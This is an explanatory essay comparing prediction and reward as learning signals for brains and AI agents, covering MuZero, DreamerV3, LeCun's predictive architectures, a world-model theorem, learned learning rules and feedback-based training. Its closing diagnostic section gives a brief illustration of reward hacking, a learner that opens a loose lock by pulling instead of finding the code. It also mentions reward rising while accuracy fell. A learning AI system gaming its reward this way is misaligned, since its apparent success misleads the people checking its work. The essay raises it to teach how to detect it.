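Byrnes expects sensory areas to learn by predicting what they will receive next, partly because learning from reward would encourage wishful thinking. If an animal enjoys ocean views, a visual system trained by reward would gradually come to see them even where there was no water. Learning by prediction avoids this, because seeing an ocean that isn't there leads to wrong predictions.

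His other reason is that a prediction error, unlike a reward, shows what to change. Suppose a learner predicts the brightness of three points in an image:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Actual | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Error | +0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |

The learner can tell from this list, or vector, of errors that it should raise its first prediction, leave the second alone and lower the third. If it received only a reward, such as minus the sum of the squared errors, it would get −0.65 and couldn't tell which prediction to change or in which direction. It could find out by changing one prediction at a time and watching the reward. That is practical with three predictions, but with an image of a million points it would take about a million tries to get the information that the errors provide in one.

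The obvious objection is that people seem to learn to see from the results of their actions. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a premature baby has an infection before tests confirm it, from signs that others overlook. Chess masters see threats that beginners miss. Byrnes replies that reward affects this learning indirectly, by training people to direct their eyes and attention to places that yield useful information. The sensory areas then learn faster about whatever people attend to, but still by prediction. He later restricted his claim to the early stages of sensory processing and allowed at least one exception among the higher visual areas. This restriction is sensible, since reward affects what an animal looks at and therefore what it can learn to predict.

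This fits into a larger theory described in an essay in Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly inborn steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies perhaps hundreds or thousands of different training signals. The details are far from confirmed, according to the essay. One of its examples, birdsong, shows how the two sorts of learning can depend on each other. A young songbird first memorises an older bird's song by listening to it. It then practises thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to the remembered song or further from it. The bird learns to sing from something like a reward, but it couldn't compute that reward without the memory it had formed by listening.

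### Taking signals away from agents

None of this shows that a learner needs prediction. Animals might use it only because evolution happened to provide it. With artificial agents, researchers can give two otherwise similar learners different signals and compare them.

These agents have a world model, an internal way to predict what will happen next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, because people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models of how actions change the environment. For the signal claim, the important difference between world models is what the agent learns them from.

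MuZero, which DeepMind described fully in 2020, is the best case for reward. Like AlphaZero, it searches ahead before it acts, but nobody gives it the rules that determine what its moves lead to. It turns what it observes into an internal state, predicts the next internal state for each action it considers, and from each of these predicts three things:

- the reward it will receive next
- the value of that state
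- the policy that its search will favour

MuZero's training corrects only its predictions of reward, value and policy. Its internal state doesn't have to resemble the screen or the board. Since its search also aims at reward, every training target ultimately derives from reward. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on Atari games. A designer can therefore get a useful world model from reward alone, at least in games.

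However, MuZero needed 20 billion frames of play on each Atari game, which is more than ten years at normal speed. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns from two hours of play. Its main addition is a self-supervised loss, a training signal that comes from the agent's own observations. The agent predicts its next internal state, then converts the next screen into an internal state and adjusts the prediction to match it. The next screen arrives whether or not the agent has scored, so the agent can learn even during the long stretches when the reward is 0.

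Researchers usually score Atari agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester:

| Agent | Play per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Over ten years | 2,041% |
| MuZero | Two hours | 23% |
| DreamerV3 | Two hours | 49% |
| EfficientZero | Two hours | 109% |

The first figure covers 57 games and the others a standard set of 26, so only the last three are directly comparable. EfficientZero differs from MuZero in two other ways, but removing only the self-supervised loss cut the average score by more than half, a bigger drop than removing either of the other changes caused.

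DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of reward with another learning signal. Its world model compresses each image into an internal state, and learns partly by reconstructing the image from that state and partly by predicting rewards. The agent then practises on sequences of events imagined by the model. In tests on 14 tasks, the team stopped either the reward-related errors or the reconstruction errors from shaping the internal state. Performance fell comparatively little without the reward-related errors, and far more without the reconstruction errors. Both versions of the agent still used reward to choose actions, so the result concerns how the agent learned to represent the world, not whether it needed a goal.

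Reconstruction has a drawback too. An agent that has to reconstruct the whole screen may use most of its capacity on moving clouds and miss a ball only a few pixels wide. Reward provides little detail, but it does indicate which details matter, so MuZero's model can ignore the clouds, which don't affect the score.

Dreamer 4, a successor from 2025, learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and needed the players' keyboard and mouse inputs for only a small part of them. It then used reward to improve its policy inside the model, without playing the real game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes a sequence of more than 20,000 actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it this way, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

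### LeCun's cake

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake is learning by prediction, the icing is supervised learning, and the cherry on top is reinforcement learning. He based the proportions on how much information each kind of learning provides. He estimated that an agent gets a few bits from an occasional reward, 10 to 10,000 bits from a human label, and millions of bits from predicting part of a video.

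A blind first try at the four-dial lock provides about 0.0015 bits of information about the combination on average, but a learner that happens to see the owner open the lock gets all 13.3 bits at once, with no reward.

But it also sees the owner's coat, the pattern on the wallpaper and the angle of the light, and these take up far more bits than the code. LeCun's figures count everything a learner could predict, most of which will never matter to it. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much useful information prediction provides, much as the earlier comparison between a worked solution and a mark of right or wrong did. But even if only one bit in 10,000 is useful, a million bits of video contain 100 useful ones, still more than most rewards could provide.

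To avoid the problem of irrelevant detail, LeCun proposes that a network should predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. The summary for a video of a tree in the wind might include the tree and leave out the position of each leaf. However, a network that gives every scene the same summary can predict it perfectly while learning nothing, so designers have to add something that forces the summaries to differ.

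In 2025, his group at Meta reported a fairly large test of the idea. They trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The network could then control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere. It predicted the results of various actions and chose the one whose result came closest to a picture of the goal. It received no reward for the task at any stage.

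### What prediction leaves open

Someone had to supply the picture, however, because prediction alone gives a robot no reason to prefer a cup on the shelf to a cup on the floor. The picture, and the rule that a closer match is better, served the same purpose as a reward. LeCun's own plan for an intelligent machine, published in 2022, includes a fixed module that measures something like discomfort and another that learns to predict it. The discomfort and its prediction are very close to a reward and a value with the signs reversed.

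Defenders of reward can therefore accept nearly all the evidence above, since Silver and colleagues had already allowed for extra signals that help an agent gain reward. The rats, for instance, used their knowledge of the maze when there was food to get. But the defenders can't keep the stronger claim that the learning itself comes from reward, at least for mammals. In artificial agents, that claim seems to hold only when designers can provide a great deal of experience.

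They can also argue that a world model doesn't have to be a separate ingredient, because any agent that becomes good enough at reaching goals will have acquired one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this under certain conditions. The question used to be a matter of opinion, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without internal ones.

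### The world-model theorem

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the tool, then find the machine", and it may offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or alert an engineer". The number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is its failure rate, then for every goal up to depth n,

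chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

When δ is 0.1, an agent has to reach a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible agent would reach it 80% of the time.

The environment must also have a finite number of states, allow the agent to get from any state to any other, and have transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must see the full state, have at least two actions to choose from, and always do the same thing in the same circumstances.

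Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out an environment's probabilities by giving a competent agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent may choose between two goals: that the door opens more than k times in 100 pushes, or that it opens k times or fewer. The agent must show its choice by its first action. A competent agent will pick the first goal when k is 20 and the second when k is 90. As k rises, the agent will switch at about 70, which shows an observer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. An agent that switched at 40 would fail too often to count as competent.

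If p is the true probability of some result of an action, the estimate obtained in this way has an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with p at 0.7, the limits are:

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that can pursue long enough sequences must contain an accurate model, even if it usually fails, except when it comes to rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 times, the model's error may be as large as 0.0047 at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, which is nearly five times the event's probability. A quite competent agent could therefore know nothing useful about a rare accident.

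The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal for all these goals even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Thorndike's cat needed one response to one box, so it could have escaped without a model.

Real agents are often good at some goals and very bad at others, which violates the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't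 see the whole state and to environments and agents outside the original assumptions. It also shows that the proof needs only a narrower range of goals, each with at most two alternatives.

### What a capable agent contains, and what taught it

"Contain" has a rather weak meaning here. A book that listed the best action for every goal and every situation would contain a world model, because a reader could recover the environment's probabilities from it, but the book would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

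The theorem also doesn't show where the model came from, because it holds however the agent was trained or designed. Its description of the environment doesn't include a reward. Equally capable agents would all have to contain a model, whether they learned from rewards for reaching their goals, learned by predicting video, or were written by hand.

Both sides can therefore find some support in the theorem. If reward alone ever produced a general agent, that agent would have learned a world model because it needed one, which is one case of the abilities claim. Richens and colleagues conclude that designers have less reason to avoid building a model explicitly if their agent will have to learn one anyway. Designers would still have to decide whether to teach the model through reward, as in MuZero, or through prediction as well, as in EfficientZero. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either,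 but the designer of a robot that can practise for only two hours, rather than ten years, would have good reason to add prediction.

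## Designing a learning agent

Whether to teach by prediction as well as reward is only one of a designer's choices. The agent also needs a source of candidates, a way to direct credit, a bias that carries lessons over to new cases, and an objective. Five current designs differ on nearly all of these:

| Design | Source of candidates | What directs credit | What carries over | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
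| Text pretraining, then reward | Text the model finds likely | Comparison of many answers | Features learned from text | Checked answers and human preferences |
| Silver and Sutton's learning from experience | The agent's own trials and plans | Features that prove useful in planning | Features the agent invents | Rewards measured in the world |
| LeCun's predictive architecture | Action sequences tried in a world model | Summaries that omit unpredictable detail | Features learned from video | Built-in costs |
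| Byrnes's account of the brain | A generator of thoughts | Many separate predictions about each thought | A learned world model | Inborn drives |
| Reward-based pretraining | Attempts at small artificial tasks | Short stretches of context | Reasoning kept apart from facts | Rewards for solving tasks |

### Text first, then reward

Text pretraining followed by reinforcement learning has produced the strongest general systems so far. The main advantage of pretraining first is that when reinforcement learning begins, the model already writes some answers worth rewarding, for example in mathematics if it has read a lot of it. OpenAI says it built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, through work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). It reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics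 problems. That score is strong evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human data will soon stop being enough. Developers have already used most of the best text, and existing text doesn't contain discoveries people have yet to make. Silver and Sutton want agents that act and learn over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer. An agent that helps someone get fit might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward, then change the combination when the person complains. This partly addresses the argument for vector rewards, because the system keeps the separate measurements.

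Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. People supplied only about one proof in a thousand, but AlphaProof had those proofs before it generated its own. It also had a reliable way to check its proofs, while a fitness adviser has no comparable way to check its advice.

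Sutton has a more detailed plan called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the tree. An OaK agent would repeat four steps:

1. Invent new features of its situation and rank them by usefulness.
2. For each high-ranking feature, set itself the problem of bringing that feature about without giving up too much ordinary reward.
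3. Learn an option that solves the problem, and a model that predicts where the option leads.
4. Plan with these models, and keep the features that turn out to help.

Reward would then influence what the agent notices and tries, as well as what it chooses. In the room with 20 features, an agent might learn an option for switching on the lamp, find that this makes the first code work, and keep the lamp on its list. But OaK is a research plan, and some of its parts don't yet work reliably. It needs networks that can keep learning indefinitely, whereas ordinary deep networks tend to get worse at learning new things if they are trained for long enough. It also needs a good way to generate candidate features, which is itself a hard problem.

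### Planning with predictions

An agent with LeCun's architecture generates possible sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. V-JEPA 2, the robot controller from the previous section, is a partial test of this. To pick something up and put it elsewhere, it needed pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the object. V-JEPA 2 plans at only one level, while LeCun's full design has several, from vague to detailed.

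Byrnes proposes a similar arrangement for the brain, with more emphasis on where goals come from. A thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces one thought at a time, such as "I'll walk to the well". Many thought assessors each predict one consequence, such as a cool taste, pain or goosebumps. The inborn steering system combines these predictions with signals from the body and rates the thought. If the rating is good, the thought persists and can lead to action. Otherwise, another thought replaces it. This is generate-and-test in Dennett's inner environment, except that several consequences of each candidate are predicted separately before it gets a single rating.

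An experiment with rats shows why the scorecard might matter. The rats had learned to avoid a cue that came before unpleasantly salty water. When researchers deprived them of salt for the first time, they approached the cue before they had tasted the water while salt-deprived. A single stored value for the cue would still have been negative. If the brain also stores a prediction that the cue leads to salt, the steering system can rate that prediction differently when the body needs salt.

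Nobody has built an agent on Byrnes's full plan. Someone who tried would have to write the steering system by hand, including whatever produces kindness or curiosity in people. Evolution developed the human version by trial and error over a very long time.

### Starting with reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that text pretraining is the wrong starting point for general intelligence. A model can get better at predicting text by learning which words occur together, without learning the reasoning behind them. Later training by reward starts from these shallow habits, and the model may never move beyond them. Han and colleagues compare this with Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games and AlphaZero then surpassed it without using any.

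AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. An agent trained only by reward won every game against one that only imitated top players. It also won 66% of games against an agent that imitated first and then learned from reward, with a mild penalty for moving away from what it had imitated. When that penalty was stronger, the reward-only agent won 92%. Han and colleagues expect that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, the agent that imitated first would reach the same policy as the reward-only agent. The experiment may therefore test the penalty more than it tests learning from people.

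They couldn't run the same comparison with a language model, because there are far too many possible texts for one to learn from scratch by reward. Instead they started from a small Qwen model that had already learned from text, and tested it on finding vectors at right angles to a given one:

| Training | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Reward only | 94% | 93% |
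| Worked answers, then reward | 100% | 80% |

Because the worked answers left out the reasoning, a model trained on them stopped writing any, and reward had no reasoning to strengthen. This is a good reason to avoid training on bare answers, but a poor reason to avoid text pretraining, which had already brought the model to 89%.

Han and colleagues also tested models on simple tasks in two deliberately obscure programming languages. The models averaged only 12% in one and 29% in the other, although they could easily do such tasks in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reward training after text pretraining, did best overall. These were models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

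Their remedy is to train by reward on artificial tasks with a tiny vocabulary, enlarge the vocabulary gradually, and store facts in a separate memory. They acknowledge that such training is expensive, that skills from artificial tasks may not transfer to language, and that reasoning may not be separable from knowledge. The proposal is worth testing, but so far it has much less evidence behind it than the method it would replace.

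### Letting reward shape the learning rule

People invented the policy-gradient rule and temporal-difference learning, but researchers have also used reward to find learning rules automatically. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues found a rule on toy problems that worked to some extent on Atari games. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another, which they called DiscoRL.

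In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network serves as the learning rule, in place of a written formula. It receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets towards which the agent adjusts its policy and predictions. Some of the predictions have no predefined meaning, and training determines how the meta-network uses them. Its parameters are random at first, so its targets are useless. Many agents learn from it in different games, and training then adjusts its parameters in the direction that would have increased those agents' rewards. After training, new agents can use the rule in games that were not used to discover it.

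Oh and colleagues first trained a rule on 57 Atari games, then another, Disco103, on 103 environments. They report that the rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, including unfamiliar kinds of game, and that training on more varied games produced better rules. Some of the free predictions came to anticipate large rewards. The system had therefore used reward to learn how to learn from reward. This is good evidence for the signal claim, at least in games, but not for the mechanism claim, because a large network that sets targets for other predictions is much more complicated than a rule that strengthens rewarded actions.

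The search was expensive. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, notes that Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours to discover. He also ran a small independent comparison with DQN, the 2015 DeepMind method that scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Five new agents per method learned each game for 4 million steps. Higher scores are better:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
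| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six games, which suggests that a discovered rule can lose its advantage in conditions unlike those it was discovered in. This doesn't refute the original results, which came from much larger networks that took the screen as input and had far more training. Gaspard's agents took the console's memory as input instead, and in the tests the DQN agents always took their best action while the Disco103 agents chose partly at random.

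Gaspard also trained his own rule on 16 games he had generated with random neural networks. Agents learned better with it than with an untrained rule on all 26 games he tried, but they did worse than DQN on all six games in the table. His generated games gave a reward at every step and lasted only 128 steps, so the rule got little training on delayed rewards.

### Criticism in place of a score

A program that fails its tests often produces an error message, such as "division by zero" with a line number. Standard training by reward discards this message and uses only the reward of 0. In the lock example, learning which dials were wrong after a blind first try would provide about 1.9 bits of information, over 1,000 times as much as learning only whether the lock opened.

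Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to turn such messages into credit for individual tokens. The model answers a question and receives the feedback. The same model then reads its old answer again with the feedback in view, and recalculates how likely each token should have been. The score for a token is

log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

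Suppose a model writes a program to list the numbers from 1 to n, then gets feedback that the list should have excluded n. If seeing the feedback lowers the probability it gives to the faulty "+ 1" in its program from 0.8 to 0.2, that token scores ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Tokens whose probability stays the same score 0. Training then moves the model's behaviour without the feedback towards its behaviour with it. GRPO would have given every token in the program the same score.

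An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on recent competitive programming problems rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with this method. The method reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Part of the gain came from assigning credit more accurately to each token. But the method still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the scores over each answer, so that every token got the same credit, as in GRPO. The extra information in the feedback was therefore useful by itself.

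The method can also help before the first success. At that stage GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, but the error messages still differ. On very hard programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. However, the model has to be able to interpret the feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than GRPO.

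*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback to improve a model's instructions without changing its parameters. The program runs the model on a few problems, then gives a language model the instructions, attempts, scores and any error messages, and prompts it to write better instructions. It keeps a new version if the score improves. It also keeps any version that does best on at least one problem, even if its average is lower, so that one early success doesn't end the search. On four tasks, this selection rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the version with the best average.

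They compared GEPA with GRPO on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO had 24,000 trials per task:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
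| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks with less than a third as many trials. More trials would presumably have helped it, if they made any difference. The exception was AIME, a competition mathematics test. Written advice such as "search for the wider region, not the parish" can fix a search in one step, but advice probably can't replace practice in competition mathematics.

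Both methods still use success to decide what to keep or imitate. They add a better generator, which uses the model's existing knowledge of language to work out what went wrong. A learner without that knowledge would learn nothing from the message about division by zero.

### The machinery around a model

An agent's score depends on the model's training and on its harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from September 2026 for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, built around features of OpenAI's service, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

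The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody retrained Astra between the two tests, so training does not explain the 37-point gap. A player that repeatedly loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules again, however good it is at doing so. A comparison of two training methods therefore needs to use the same harness for both, or the effect of better memory may be mistaken for that of a better learning rule.

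### Finding out why a learner has stalled

A learner that has stopped improving may need better candidates, better credit, a better bias or a better objective. The symptoms differ, and a simple measurement can test each diagnosis:

| Symptom | Where to look | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | Candidates | Share of problems solved at least once in many tries, before training |
| Successes but no improvement | Credit | How much changing one feature or step affects success, compared with how much weight the learner gives it |
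| Improvement but no transfer | Generalisation | Gap between familiar cases and new ones on which the likely rules disagree |
| Rising reward but wrong behaviour | Objective | Share of rewarded attempts that pass an independent check |

When the reward stays at zero, it helps to rule out a broken test first. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises checking the program that reads the model's answers. The model may be writing "x = 12" while the checker accepts only "12". In that case the answers are fine, and more exploration would waste time.

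Averages can also hide why learning has stalled. If a learner always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it has nothing left to learn from the easy half and no successful candidates for the hard half. Its steady 50% success rate could be mistaken for a problem of credit. Verma therefore recommends checking whether the task is within reach when rewards arrive but the success rate stays flat. Where possible, the measurements should be made problem by problem.

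Small tests can also mislead designers. Verma describes a comparison on 36 examples whose ranking changed when he extended it to 500. At a success rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves a score by about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and about 2 with 500. He also reports a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so designers should check the agent's behaviour from the start of training, not only after the reward has stopped rising.

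### Diagnosing the lock

Suppose a learner has tried the four-dial lock 500 times and never opened it. The experimenter first enters the right code to make sure the lock opens and the reward arrives. The 500 failures mean little by themselves, since a learner guessing at random would fail all 500 tries about 95% of the time. A better test is to give the learner 500 tries on each of 100 other locks. Random guessing would open about five. If the learner opens 60, its guesses suit most owners, and the first lock's owner is unusual. If it opens none, it is probably leaving out whole classes of codes and should draw some of its tries from all 10,000.

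In the room with two known codes, a learner that picks between them at random succeeds half the time, so it already has the right candidates. If it still succeeds only 50% of the time after 200 tries, the experimenter can change one feature of the room at a time and check which code works. Switching the lamp changes the working code, and opening the curtain doesn't. If the learner changes its choice with the curtain and ignores the lamp, it is crediting the wrong feature. The test would also work if the code depended on whether the lamp and curtain matched, because changing either one would then change the working code.

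Next, suppose the learner always opens a lock whose code is the lock's serial number reversed. The experimenter gives it a second lock with a different serial number but the same rule, and watches its first try. If the learner enters the old code, more practice on the first lock won't help it learn the rule, and it needs to practice on locks with different serial numbers.

Finally, suppose the reward comes from a sensor that detects when the lock opens, and the lock is old and loose. The learner finds that a hard pull opens it whatever the dials show. The reward rises to 1 on every try, including on other loose locks, so the first three measurements show nothing wrong. An experimenter who looks at the dials after 20 rewarded openings will probably find the right code on none of them. With better candidates or more accurate credit assignment, the learner would only learn to pull sooner. The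 experimenter has to change the reward so that it comes only when the lock opens with the right code.
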